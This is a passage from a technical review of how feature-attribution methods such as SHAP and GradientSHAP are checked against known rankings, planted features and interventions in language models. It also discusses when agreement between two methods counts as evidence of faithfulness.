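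Agarwal and colleagues suggest that such results can help identify the limitations of existing methods. SHAP's low score doesn't reveal a limitation, because correct SHAP values should differ from the coefficients. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, call coefficients an inappropriate reference for SHAP for this reason.

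OpenXAI's second score agrees with its first, but the agreement is not independent support for either, because both favour features with large coefficients. The second score adds a little Gaussian noise to the top-ranked features and measures the change in output. On HELOC, the change was 0.076 for plain gradients, 0.045 for SHAP and 0.039 for random scores. As in the earlier comparison of noise and zeros, noise of equal size changes the output more when a feature's coefficient is large.

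Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, object that coefficients give every applicant the same reference explanation, although explanations of single predictions should differ between applicants. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) describes this use of coefficients as deliberately promoting gradient methods and LIME. Coefficients are still a fair reference for a method meant to measure sensitivity to small changes.

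Rawal and colleagues also object that the scores stay the same when a model's coefficients change from 0.99 and 0.01 to 0.99 and 0.98. This objection is weaker, because the same thing happens in any comparison of rankings, whatever the reference.

### Models with an additive formula

Carmichael and Scheirer chose contributions instead. They built models whose output is a sum of separate parts, for example

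F(x) = x₁ + exp(x₄) + log(x₁·x₄) + x₄/x₁

In an additive model, each part of the formula is the amount its features add to the output, so the formula gives the correct explanation. Researchers generated 2,000 such models. They also trained additive models on real data, including neural networks that process features in separate subnetworks and add up the results.

An interaction such as x₄/x₁ involves two features, but the methods they tested give one score per feature. They therefore group features that share a part of the model, add up each method's scores within a group, and compare the sum with the group's true contribution. They also correct for the fact that SHAP measures contributions relative to the average output. The table gives the error for the additive neural networks as a cosine distance, where 0 is a perfect match. SHAPR, a version of SHAP that accounts for correlations between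 features, could not handle two of the datasets.

| Dataset | LIME | SHAP | SHAPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | 0.182 | 0.001 | 0.209 |
| COMPAS (repeat offending) | 0.062 | 0.001 | – |
| HELOC | 0.193 | 0.001 | – |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.253 | 0.049 | 0.175 |

SHAP is almost perfect on HELOC in this benchmark, but its correlation on the same dataset was only 0.291 in OpenXAI. Although the models differ, the results differ mainly because OpenXAI compares SHAP with coefficients, while this benchmark compares it with contributions.

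This benchmark's design also puts some methods at a disadvantage. LIME returns the slopes of a local linear model, and Carmichael and Scheirer multiply them by the feature values to get contributions. This is correct when a feature's effect is a straight line, but not when it is a curve. Where the curve is flat, LIME's slope may be zero, so the feature gets no credit, a fault LIME shares with plain gradients.

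They were surprised that SHAPR did worse than SHAP, but SHAPR's definition explains at least some of the gap. SHAPR accounts for correlations, so it can give credit to features the model ignores, like the number of credit cards in the earlier example, even though the formula gives those features no credit.

Error rose with the number of features and interactions for all the methods, and Carmichael and Scheirer conclude that every method eventually fails. SHAP's errors must come from the estimation, for instance from too few samples, not from the definition. If absent features take their values from background rows, the exact Shapley values within a group always add up to the group's output minus its average, so exact SHAP would score perfectly on every formula after the correction.

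The same holds for GradientSHAP on smooth formulas. However, the test doesn't check how a method splits an interaction between features. GradientSHAP and the Shapley value can rank the features of x₁·x₂² + 0.2·x₁ in opposite orders, but both would pass because the two features form one group. In the four-part formula above, x₁ and x₄ also form one group, so the test checks only their total.

### Knowing the data but not the model

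Many researchers design a dataset instead of a model and then train an ordinary network on it. Agarwal and colleagues explain that the network may not rely on the features that determine the labels. Suppose the labels depend only on features A and B, but C and D are correlated with them. A network could predict well from C and D alone. A faithful attribution would then rank C and D first, which would count as an error if the correct ranking were based on the data.

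This problem occurs in practice. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on images with relevant objects both in the centre and at the edge. The network classified every training image correctly using only the objects at the edge. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022) re-examined an earlier benchmark that placed dogs and birds on matching backgrounds and assumed that the network relied on the background. A network trained on those images could classify them well from either the background alone or the animals alone.

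OpenXAI's synthetic datasets reduce the risk by making the features independent, so a model can't use one feature as a substitute for another. Features in real photographs can't be made independent, so Zhou and colleagues found a different solution.

### Planting the only useful feature

Their method makes the original task impossible and then adds a new clue.

1. Take photographs of two similar bird species and assign each one a new label at random.
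2. Add an artefact, such as a watermark, to every photograph with a positive label and leave the others unchanged.
3. Train a network and keep it only if it classifies more than 95 percent of the test photographs correctly.

The birds are no longer related to the labels, so a network that ignores the watermark would be right about half the time. With 200 test photographs, the chance of getting 95 percent right by guessing is below 1 in 10⁴³. A missing watermark is also a clue, so the reference covers the area where the watermark would be, even in photographs that lack it.

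Seventy of 100 networks passed the accuracy threshold. Zhou and colleagues then measured how much of the total absolute attribution fell inside the reference area, which should be close to 100 percent. None of the five methods they tested (plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) reached this consistently. SHAP did best, averaging 69 percent when the area covered 40 percent of the image, compared with the 40 percent expected from a random map.

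The target of 100 percent is slightly too strict. High accuracy shows that the artefact decides the class, but the rest of the photograph may still affect the output. Suppose a network computes 10·w + b, where w is 1 with a watermark and −1 without, and b varies between −3 and 3 with the background. The network classifies every photograph correctly because b is too small to change the sign of the output. But for a watermarked photograph with b = 3, a faithful attribution from a zero baseline gives the background 3/13 of the credit, or 23 percent.

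A second result avoids some of this difficulty. As a network learns to rely on the artefact, its accuracy rises, and the artefact's share of the attribution should rise too. That share rose fairly consistently for SHAP with watermarks, but only slightly or erratically for most other combinations of method and artefact.

Zhou and colleagues also tested attention. They gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. A BiLSTM with attention classified over 97 percent of the reviews correctly, which it could do only by using the articles. Over 11 training runs, the articles received on average only 10.3 percent of the attention, compared with their 7.9 percent share of the words. The heatmap is therefore wrong about which words mattered, though the weights may still be accurate for the BiLSTM's hidden states.

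This design establishes which area of the image matters, but not how the pixels within it should be ranked. A network might recognise the watermark by a single letter, yet any ranking of the pixels inside the area would still count as correct. The test can detect when a method highlights the wrong area, but it can't confirm the order of the top features, which a reference ranking has to get right.

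### Weights set by hand

Zhang and colleagues dispensed with training and set a network's weights themselves. Their main network finds which of several colours covers the most pixels in an image. For each colour it has three detectors, I_R, I_G and I_B, for the red, green and blue values. Each outputs 1 for the exact target value and 0 for every other whole number. The network combines them as

C(r, g, b) = ReLU(I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) − 2)

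where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so C is 1 only if all three values match. Later layers count the matching pixels and turn the counts into probabilities. One version has 17 layers and about 675,000 parameters. Every pixel in a target colour matters equally and background pixels don't matter at all, so the designers know which pixels are relevant and in which direction each one pushes the output.

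They scored methods by F1 and set the pass mark at 0.5. F1 combines the share of the attribution that falls on relevant pixels with the share of relevant pixels that the attribution covers. Deep SHAP passed when they ignored the signs of the scores but failed when they scored positive and negative pixels separately. The method gave opposite signs to neighbouring pixels of similar colour.

Integrated Gradients passed when the baseline was the true background colour, a very dark grey (20, 20, 20). It failed with a black baseline (0, 0, 0), the default in many applications. The background pixels then differ from the baseline, which represents absent features, so they can receive attribution.

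Zhang and colleagues did not report on GradientSHAP, but we can predict some of its results. GradientSHAP usually takes its baselines from the data. If a baseline image has a coloured patch where the input has only background, GradientSHAP can give those background pixels a nonzero score. The answer key would count this as an error, but the score is correct by GradientSHAP's own definition, because the input lacks a patch that the baseline has.

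Sampling would be a problem even with the true background as the only baseline. Consider a detector for orange, (255, 127, 0), in a version of the network that ignores all unlisted colours. The three values differ from the background by 235, 107 and 20, or 362 in total. Near the end of the line from baseline to input, the detector's output is

1 − 362 · (1 − α)

and everywhere else it is zero. The gradient therefore differs from zero only on the last 1/362 of the line. With five random points, Captum's default, GradientSHAP would miss this stretch in 98.6 percent of runs and give every orange pixel a score of zero. If one of the five points did land there, the scores would be about 72 times too large. With 200 points, 57 percent of runs would still miss it. Trained networks probably have few detectors this narrow, but the example shows how wrong a small sample can be when the long-run average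 is exactly right.

Zhang and colleagues also used the hand-built network to check deletion and insertion tests. They ranked the attribution methods by each test and compared these rankings with the one based on the known pixels. The Spearman correlation was 0.61 for the deletion test and 0.42 for the insertion test. They then added channels that respond unpredictably to unfamiliar colours, as a trained network might. The correlations fell to 0.47 and 0.02, so the insertion test's ranking was almost unrelated to the correct one.

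### GradientSHAP and five preset effects

Langbein, Koenen and Wright (2025) tested GradientSHAP against a feature ranking set in advance in *Gradient-based Explanations for Deep Learning Survival Models*. Survival models predict how likely a patient is to be alive at each future time. The paper's method, GradSHAP(t), applies GradientSHAP separately at each of these times.

The ranking test used simulated patients with five features that raised or lowered the logarithm of the hazard (the momentary risk of death). The size of the effect increased in even steps from one feature to the next. For neural networks trained on this data, GradSHAP(t) ranked the features over 300 test patients in almost the same order as SurvSHAP(t), a slower SHAP estimator that doesn't use gradients. Both rankings matched the preset order, but the ranking from SurvLIME, a version of LIME, did not.

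Only one of the 120 possible orders of five features is correct, so GradientSHAP is unlikely to have found it by luck. But the task is easy for gradient methods. In the simulation, the features affect survival only through a weighted sum, w₁·x₁ + … + w₅·x₅, so each feature's gradient is its weight times a factor that all the features share. If the features vary by similar amounts, plain gradients, GradientSHAP and exact Shapley values should all recover the same order. The result is good evidence that GradientSHAP works on models of this kind, but it doesn't show whether the method works on models with strong interactions.

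In another simulation in the same paper, one feature was harmful until time 2 and protective afterwards. CoxTime and DeepHit learned this reversal, and their gradients showed it. DeepSurv could not learn it because it assumes that a feature multiplies the hazard by the same factor at all times, and its gradients showed no reversal. If the simulated effect were used as ground truth, DeepSurv's explanation would count as wrong, but Langbein and colleagues rightly treat it as a correct description of that network.

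### Suppressor variables

Some features are useful to a model even though they are unrelated to what it predicts. For instance, background pixels may reveal the lighting in a photograph, which lets a network correct the brightness of the object. Statisticians call such features suppressor variables because the model uses them to remove noise from other features.

Suppose the target y is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and n is normally distributed noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3. The model receives x₁ = y + n and x₂ = n, and computes f = x₁ − x₂, which equals y. The best possible guess of y is right 63 percent of the time using x₁ alone, 50 percent using x₂ alone, and 100 percent using both. If the baselines come from the data, GradientSHAP gives mean absolute scores of about 2.5 for x₁ and 2.4 for x₂, so the suppressor, x₂, looks nearly as important as the feature that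 contains the signal.

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, would count the score for x₂ as a false positive. They require an important feature to be linked to the target, either statistically or by construction. They worry that people will misread attributions. For example, a doctor might take x₂ for a sign of disease when it has nothing to do with the disease.

The argument for giving x₂ a nonzero score is that the model uses it. Raising x₂ by 1 lowers the output by 1, and a score of zero would hide this from anyone who wants to know what the model responds to. The Shapley formula also credits x₂ with 18.5 of the 50 percentage points by which the model's accuracy exceeds chance.

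The dispute comes from the same ambiguity as IFENet's term "true importance". A researcher looking for causes or markers of a disease has good reason to exclude suppressors. But faithfulness concerns what the model computes, and by that standard GradientSHAP is right to give x₂ a high score.

In XAI-TRIS, Clark and colleagues trained networks to classify small images containing T and L shapes on noisy backgrounds, then ran 16 attribution methods, including GradientSHAP. The methods usually scored worse when the background noise was smooth than when each pixel's noise was independent. In smooth noise, a pixel beside a shape carries information about the noise on the shape, so it can act as a suppressor. The lower scores could come from attribution errors or from correct attributions to suppressor pixels. Because the networks were trained and not built by hand, nobody knows how much they used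 those pixels.

One of their controls was a Laplace filter, which marks edges in an image without using the network. It outscored nearly all the attribution methods on two of the four tasks when the background was smooth, so a high score on those tasks is weak evidence that a method describes the network.

The same dispute applies to AXE, Rawal and colleagues' alternative to ground truth. AXE takes an explanation's top-ranked features, finds the real data points with the most similar values on those features, and checks whether the model's outputs for them predict its output for the original input. This check would fail x₂ alone in the example above, although the model depends on it, and would partly pass the number of cards in the earlier example of debt and credit cards, although the model ignores it.

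### From small models to large ones

A method's failure on a known model is usually more informative than its success. In Zhang and colleagues' test, one bad result proves that a method isn't reliable for every network of that type, but one good result doesn't prove that it is. Carmichael and Scheirer argue that a method which fails on their additive models should not be expected to work on typical networks, which have more interactions. This reasoning is sound as long as the method is meant to measure the same thing as the known ranking. SHAP's score of 0.291 in OpenXAI is not a failure in this sense, because SHAP measures something different from the benchmark's ranking.

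Successes on simple models carry over to complex ones less well than failures do, because simple models are often additive or nearly so, and attribution methods tend to agree on such models. In Neely and colleagues' experiments, GradientSHAP and Deep SHAP agreed well on the BiLSTM's sentiment tasks but hardly at all on DistilBERT. Both methods could pass a test on an additive model, but at least one of them would still estimate SHAP values poorly on DistilBERT.

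Like size, architecture is an obstacle. Clark and colleagues found that explanations for the same task could differ greatly between networks with different architectures, even when the networks predicted about equally well. A good result for GradientSHAP on one architecture may therefore not hold for another of the same size.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that, before using an attribution method to explain a model, developers train another model of the same kind on data with a planted feature that it has to use, then check that the method finds that feature. This tests the method at a realistic scale, with the same settings and baselines. However, the approach works best for conspicuous features. SHAP found larger watermarks more reliably than smaller ones, and people most need an attribution method for artefacts they would not notice themselves.

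## Comparing attributions of internal features with interventions

Models with a known ranking tend to be small or artificial. In an ordinary language model, researchers can get a reference by changing one internal activation, letting the rest of the model run, and recording how the output changes. This intervention measures an effect, so the reference doesn't depend on any attribution method.

Individual numbers inside a language model are poor targets for this, because each one usually plays a part in many unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore often use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations in terms of more meaningful features. If z is the layer's vector for one token, the autoencoder approximates it as

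z ≈ b + a₁·d₁ + a₂·d₂ + …

where b is a constant vector, dⱼ is a fixed direction for feature j, and aⱼ is that feature's activation. The autoencoder has far more features than z has numbers, but most are inactive on any given token. One feature might be active only on words of praise, for example.

### SHAP scores and measured effects in GPT-2 Small

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) tests whether SHAP finds the autoencoder features that influence a language model. The researchers studied GPT-2 Small, an old model with 124 million parameters, using an autoencoder with 32,768 features for layer 7. They used film reviews from SST-2 and read the features at each review's last token.

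Xie and Al-Moubayed used SHAP to explain two probes they had trained, rather than the language model itself. The probes are small classifiers that predict from the feature activations whether a review is positive. One, a logistic regression, classified 76 percent of the validation reviews correctly, and the other, a neural network with 32 hidden units, classified 74 percent correctly. For the main comparison, they kept the 116 features that had a nonzero weight in the logistic regression and were active in at least 5 percent of the validation reviews.

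They scored the features on each probe with SHAP, Integrated Gradients, and gradient times input (here, the gradient times the difference from a baseline). They averaged the scores over 2,000 reviews, with 100 training reviews as the background. Then they intervened on the same features in GPT-2. Ablation sets a feature to zero, and steering adds a fixed amount to it, which is larger for features whose activations are usually larger. They measured the change in GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

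On the neural probe, Integrated Gradients had a Spearman correlation of 0.80 with gradient times input and 0.62 with SHAP. The correlation between SHAP and gradient times input was 0.42. The table gives the attributions' correlations with the effects of steering all 116 features at the last token. Bold values remain significant after correction for multiple tests.

| Probe | Score | Correlation with size of effect | Correlation with direction of effect |
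|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP, Integrated Gradients, gradient times input | **0.26** | −0.05 |
| Linear | Probe weights | 0.10 | **0.41** |
| Neural | SHAP | **0.28** | −0.16 |
| Neural | Integrated Gradients | **0.28** | −0.05 |
| Neural | Gradient times input | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| Neural | Probe weights (size only) | −0.01 | – |

Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement among attribution methods is not evidence that the methods have found causally important features. Their results support this conclusion and are consistent with the clustering of related methods on DistilBERT. The study is weaker evidence that SHAP itself is unfaithful, because several aspects of the design would produce low correlations even if the attributions were perfect.

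The three methods share a row for the linear probe because, on any linear model with a shared baseline, they all give feature j the score wⱼ · (xⱼ − μⱼ), its weight times the difference between its activation and its background average. The correlation between their scores is therefore exactly 1, whatever the data. Xie and Al-Moubayed rightly treat this only as a check on their code. However, they count the same result three times when they report that four of eight tests on the linear probe were significant, and without the duplicates the count is two of four.

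### Why SHAP missed the direction

Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged the signed SHAP values to get one score per feature. For a linear model, such averages are mostly sampling noise when the background comes from the same kind of data as the inputs being explained, so the sign of each score is largely random.

Suppose a feature has a weight of 0.5 and an activation of 3 in a tenth of all reviews and 0 in the rest. Its average activation over the 2,000 reviews is 0.30. If it is active in 12 of the 100 background reviews, the background average is 0.36 and the score is 0.5 · (0.30 − 0.36) = −0.03. If it is active in 8, the score is +0.03. The usual method of averaging absolute values would give 0.29 in the first case and 0.25 in the second. SHAP has the same sign problem on the neural probe, because swapping the input with a background row reverses the sign of every Shapley value.

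This also affects a result that Xie and Al-Moubayed present as a main finding. They used ablation on 100 reviews to compare SHAP scores for single reviews with the averaged scores. Among active features on the linear probe, the correlation with the direction of the effect was 0.14 for the single-review scores and −0.31 for the averages. They infer that averaging destroys information about direction. That is true of signed averages, but the negative correlation may be due to chance in the one background sample. The p-values below 10⁻¹⁵ don't rule this out, because all 100 reviews share that background and therefore the same accidental signs.

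Steering also measures something different from SHAP. Adding an amount s to feature j changes the linear probe's output by wⱼ·s, regardless of the feature's current activation. The weights are therefore the right predictor of steering effects, just as coefficients were the right reference for small changes in OpenXAI. Even if Xie and Al-Moubayed had steered the probe instead of GPT-2, the signed SHAP averages would not have predicted the direction of the effect. The probe weights did predict it to some extent in GPT-2, with a correlation of 0.41.

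Ablation is closer to what SHAP measures, but the baselines differ. Ablating an inactive feature has no effect because its activation is already zero. SHAP gives the same feature a score of −wⱼ·μⱼ because it compares that zero activation with the background average, μⱼ. The baselines would match if the SHAP background were all zeros, or if ablation replaced each activation with its background average.

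The correlation of 0.26 with the size of the effects could come partly from activation size, which affects both measurements. Chance differences between sample averages tend to be larger for features with large, variable activations, and steering changes features with large activations by more. IFENet's scores and their GradientSHAP reference also shared a factor. The probe weights don't include activation size as a factor, and their correlation with the size of the effects was only 0.10.

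### Inserted and deleted sentiment

Xie and Al-Moubayed also ran a test with a known cause. In one version they deleted the only sentiment word from a review, and in the other they added a clause such as "it was wonderful" to a neutral one. They checked whether the attribution scores could distinguish the features whose activations had changed from randomly chosen other features. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a changed feature gets a higher score than an unchanged one, so guessing gives 0.5.

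The choice of background could have decided this test in advance. If the background is the original review, the SHAP score on the linear probe is

φⱼ = wⱼ · (edited activation − original activation)

Every unchanged feature then gets a score of zero, and every changed feature with a nonzero weight gets a nonzero score. Ranking by absolute score would give an AUROC of 1 even if the weights were random numbers. Xie and Al-Moubayed noticed this and used the ordinary training background instead. They also stopped choosing the unchanged features from those with the highest average SHAP scores, since that choice would have pushed the AUROC of those scores towards zero.

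With these corrections, SHAP's AUROC was 0.792 for insertions and 0.520 for deletions. Xie and Al-Moubayed take this to mean that attribution detects the presence of a feature's influence better than its absence, perhaps because a deletion spreads small changes over many features.

Two simpler explanations could account for the gap. The scores are computed on the edited review, where a feature that responded to a deleted word may be inactive and score near zero. Scoring the original review might have identified it. Also, the inserted clause comes at the end, close to the token where the features are read, while a deleted word can be anywhere.

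The success with insertions is also less impressive because averaged SHAP scores, which are the same for every review, reached 0.792 too. Explaining each review individually therefore did not improve the result. Features that are often active may simply have larger scores and change more often.

The measured effect is also an imperfect reference. GPT-2's preference between "wonderful" and "awful" moved in the expected direction for only 77 percent of deletions and 70 percent of insertions. This is better than chance, but a reference with the wrong direction for about a quarter of known edits will lower the correlation of even a perfect attribution.

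### The probe is not the language model

The most serious difficulty is that the attributions explain a probe, while the interventions measure effects on GPT-2. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this deliberately to find out whether a feature matters to the language model and not just to a classifier trained on its activations. This is a reasonable question about a probe-based pipeline, but as a test of SHAP, the comparison has the same flaw as scoring XGBoost's importances against a neural network's GradientSHAP ranking.

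SHAP values for a linear probe with a fixed background involve no approximation, so errors in the SHAP values cannot explain the low correlations. These must come from other sources, such as the averaging, the type of intervention, noise, or differences between the probe and GPT-2.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, show how a probe can predict a model's output from a feature that has no effect on it. Suppose two features always have the same activation, and the model's output equals the second feature's activation. A probe that uses only the first feature predicts the output perfectly, with a weight of 1. But changing only the first feature doesn't change the model's output. We can't detect this from any amount of ordinary data, because the two features never differ in it.

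Guo and colleagues then measured the problem in four language models, each with a sparse autoencoder, on tasks such as recalling capitals and simple arithmetic. They predicted the effect of ablating each feature in two ways. The first used a linear probe fitted to the model's own output rather than to human labels. The second multiplied the gradient of the model's output by the change that ablation makes to the feature, which is gradient times input with a baseline of zero. The table shows how often each method predicted the correct sign when ablation had an effect.

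| Model | Gradient of the model's output | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% |

The probe's rates are below 50 percent partly because a prediction of zero counts as wrong. The probe used only the last token, and many important features were active only on earlier ones. Both predictions were tested against the same ablations, so the comparison is still strong evidence that a gradient method applied to the right function can do well when a probe does badly.

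The same mismatch may not explain all of Xie and Al-Moubayed's results, because the tasks differ and Guo and colleagues compared signs for each prompt. Computing SHAP or GradientSHAP on GPT-2's own preference between "wonderful" and "awful", and then repeating the ablations, would test this directly.

Guo and colleagues also steered features by different amounts. For very small steps, the gradient matched the measured effect almost exactly, but this follows almost directly from the definition of a gradient, so it is little evidence of the gradient's value as an attribution. The gradient's predictions remained useful for steps as large as a feature's highest observed activation. At five times that size, most measured effects differed from the prediction by more than half the prediction's magnitude.

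### Gradients checked against activation patching

A related intervention, activation patching, replaces an activation with its value from a second prompt. In a common test, the first prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", which should continue with "John", and the second prompt swaps the names. Patching every part of a large model takes a separate run for each one. Attribution patching estimates the effect of each patch with less computation by multiplying the gradient by the difference between the two activations. This is gradient times input with the second prompt as the baseline, so it is closely related to GradientSHAP.

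For autoencoder features, the estimate can be excellent. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) compared it with activation patching for about 2,500 features in each of two layers of GPT-2 Small and found Pearson correlations of 0.9999 and 0.9996. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) had already found the estimates generally good, though sometimes too low. Xie and Al-Moubayed may have been the first to compare SHAP attributions of autoencoder features with measured effects, but others had already made the comparison for other attribution methods.

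The results are much less consistent for larger parts of a model. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) applied the name-swapping test to eight models. The table shows the Pearson correlation between attribution patching and activation patching for four of them. The residual stream is the running total that each layer adds to, and the MLPs are the layers that process each token separately.

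| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.20 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.01 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.47 |

A likely reason for the difference is the size of the change. Gradients describe small changes best. One autoencoder feature is a small part of a layer's vector, while patching an MLP output replaces the whole vector. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues replaced the plain gradients with rules that treat some nonlinear steps as constants, which raised the correlation for GPT-2 Large's MLP outputs from 0.01 to 0.96.

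The same estimate can also work on one architecture and fail on another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared the two kinds of patching in two robot-control models after changing words in their instructions. The correlation between them was 0.95 for GR00T N1.7 and 0.09 for π0.5. When the change reversed a direction, such as replacing "left" with "right", the gradient estimate for π0.5 had the wrong sign.

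A good overall correlation can hide errors near the top of a ranking. On the name-swapping task, Zhang and Wang found that one attention head in GPT-2 Small ranked 7th by activation patching but 27th by the gradient estimate. The gradient estimate of its effect was less than a quarter of the true value. Across several models and tasks, Kendall's τ between the two rankings of heads ranged from 0.35 to 0.72.

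GradientSHAP should be more accurate under such curvature because it samples gradients along the whole line from baseline to input. If only one component changes along the line, the integral of its gradients equals the exact effect of patching it. With ten points per head, Integrated Gradients reduced the average error for the five most important heads in GPT-2 from 18 to 3 percent on the name-swapping task. On factual prompts in Pythia-410M, the error fell only from 69 to 64 percent. But GradientSHAP normally changes all features at once, so the guarantee applies only to their total effect, not to each feature's share.

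Researchers can combine gradient estimates with some exact patching. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found that a few components often account for most of the error in the gradient estimates, with four accounting for 80 percent in a GPT-2 example. The estimates for these components also tend to be wrong in the same direction on different prompts. By measuring some effects exactly and using the errors to correct the other estimates, the researchers reduced the error in average effects on a factual task by 75 to 79 percent.

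### What an ablation leaves out

An intervention reliably shows what happened when someone changed an activation, but it does not give a complete ranking of importance. When either of two features is enough to produce the output, ablating one at a time gives both zero importance, as leave-one-out does with a loan's grade and sub-grade, while the Shapley value with a zero baseline splits the credit equally. Later layers can also partly compensate for a change in an earlier one, which makes the earlier component look less important than it was in the original run.

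Shapley values and single-feature ablations can therefore both be correct even when their correlation is low. Testing whether a SHAP estimate is accurate would require ablating groups of features in the same model and combining the results using the Shapley weights, as KernelSHAP does for inputs. For choosing a feature to switch off, the single ablation is the better guide because it directly measures the effect of switching that feature off.

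## When agreement between two methods is evidence

Known rankings and direct interventions are often unavailable, so researchers will keep comparing attribution methods with each other. Agreement with a reference supports a method's faithfulness to the extent that an unfaithful method would be unlikely to agree with it. Interpreting a correlation of 0.8 therefore requires knowing how high an unfaithful method would have scored against the same reference.

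### A small Bayesian model

Suppose a researcher thinks a new method has a 0.5 probability of being right, meaning that it ranks the model's features correctly. The reference has a 0.7 probability of being right, whether or not the new method is. The two methods always agree if both are right, never agree if only one is right, and agree with probability c if both are wrong.

If the new method is right, the two agree whenever the reference is right too, which has a probability of 0.7. If the new method is wrong, they agree only if the reference makes the same mistake, which has a probability of 0.3c. The prior of 0.5 cancels out, so by Bayes' rule

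P(right | agreement) = 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3c)

When wrong methods seldom make the same mistake (c = 0.1), agreement raises the probability that the new method is correct from 0.5 to 0.96. The probability rises only to 0.72 if they usually make the same mistake (c = 0.9), and to 0.70 if they always do (c = 1), which makes the new method as trustworthy as the reference.

In the extreme case, two methods always agree and are right or wrong together, as with two programs that implement the same formula. The reference then has the same 0.5 probability of being right as the new method. They would agree whether they were right or wrong, so their agreement leaves that probability at 0.5.

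The table repeats the calculation for a worse reference and a better one, again assuming that the two methods are right or wrong independently.

| Probability that the reference is right | c = 0.1 | c = 0.9 | c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.87 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| 0.7 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

When the reference is poor and the two methods share errors, agreement is evidence against the new method, because both results are probably wrong in the same way. Shared errors hardly matter if the reference is very good, as with the long KernelSHAP runs used to check ViaSHAP.

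Shared errors weaken the evidence from agreement much more than the evidence from disagreement. With the 0.7 reference, disagreement lowers the probability from 0.5 to 0.24 at c = 0.1 and to 0.29 at c = 0.9.

The model leaves out that real rankings are partly right and that agreement is a matter of degree. Two right methods can disagree if they define importance differently, and a right method can agree with a wrong one about most features. Nobody knows the true value of c for a pair of attribution methods, or the probability that GradientSHAP is right about a given network. The numbers therefore show the direction of each factor's effect, but can't be used to convert a published correlation into a probability.

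### Convergent validity

Psychologists have long had the same problem, because they have no ground truth for traits such as honesty. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) defines reliability as agreement between measurements of the same trait by methods that are as similar as possible, and validity as agreement when the methods are as different as possible. It treats the two as regions of one continuum, because methods can be more or less independent.

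Campbell and Fiske warn that every score reflects both the trait and the method used to measure it. In a 1934 study, Kelley and Krey measured schoolchildren's courtesy, honesty, poise and drive with both classmates' ratings and a word-association test. The classmates' ratings of different traits correlated with each other at 0.63 to 0.78, while the two measurements of the same trait correlated at only 0.10 to 0.16. From the ratings alone, someone might have concluded that courteous children are also honest, when the ratings may mostly have reflected how much classmates liked each child. Campbell and Fiske call this kind of overlap shared method variance.

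By this standard, GradientSHAP's moderate agreement with Integrated Gradients on DistilBERT is closer to evidence of reliability, because GradientSHAP is a variant of Integrated Gradients. GradientSHAP also has very low agreement with Deep SHAP, which is closer to a failed test of validity.

Campbell and Fiske also require discriminant validity, which means a measure should not correlate too highly with measures of something else. Their classic example is a test of social intelligence that R. L. Thorndike examined in 1936. Three of its subtests correlated at 0.23 to 0.31 with each other, but at 0.29 to 0.48 with subtests of general mental ability. These results gave no reason to think the test measured a separate social ability.

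The equivalent check for attributions uses a second model. Suppose a new method's ranking for a bank's network has a τ of 0.60 with GradientSHAP's ranking for that network, and 0.55 with GradientSHAP's ranking for a network that predicts something unrelated from the same table. Then most of the agreement has nothing to do with the bank's network. The check proposed earlier for language models, comparing Gemma's answers with Llama's SHAP values, follows the same logic. The second model should be expected to rely on different features, because two models trained for the same task may rely on the same features and so have similar rankings.

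Campbell and Fiske list three possible explanations for disagreement between two methods: neither measures the trait, only one does, or the trait is not a single thing. The third often applies to feature importance, which can mean, for example, a feature's coefficient or its contribution.

### Robustness and false robustness

The philosopher William Wimsatt generalised this idea to all of science. Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, calls a result robust if several independent ways of deriving or detecting it give the same answer. If each of m independent ways fails with probability p₀, all of them fail with probability

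p = p₀ᵐ

If three methods each fail 30 percent of the time, and their failures are independent, the probability that all three fail is 2.7 percent before their results are compared. Agreement rules out the cases in which only one or two failed. If wrong methods always gave the same wrong answer, the probability that all three were wrong would then be 0.027/(0.343 + 0.027), or 7 percent. If the three always failed together, it would be 30 percent, and the second and third methods would add no evidence.

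Wimsatt describes a case in which biologists mistook shared assumptions for robustness. Michael Wade reviewed twelve mathematical models of group selection, in which evolution favours traits because they help a group survive or multiply. Nearly all the models predicted that group selection would rarely matter, but in Wade's own experiments with flour beetles, it had strong effects under a wide range of conditions.

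The models came from different biologists, some of them sympathetic to group selection, and most of their simplifying assumptions differed. However, every model made at least three of the same five unrealistic assumptions, each of which made group selection look weaker.

Attribution methods can share a bad assumption. For example, Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP and DeepLIFT could agree on a misleading ranking if a researcher gave all three the same unsuitable baseline.

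### How does anyone know that two methods are independent?

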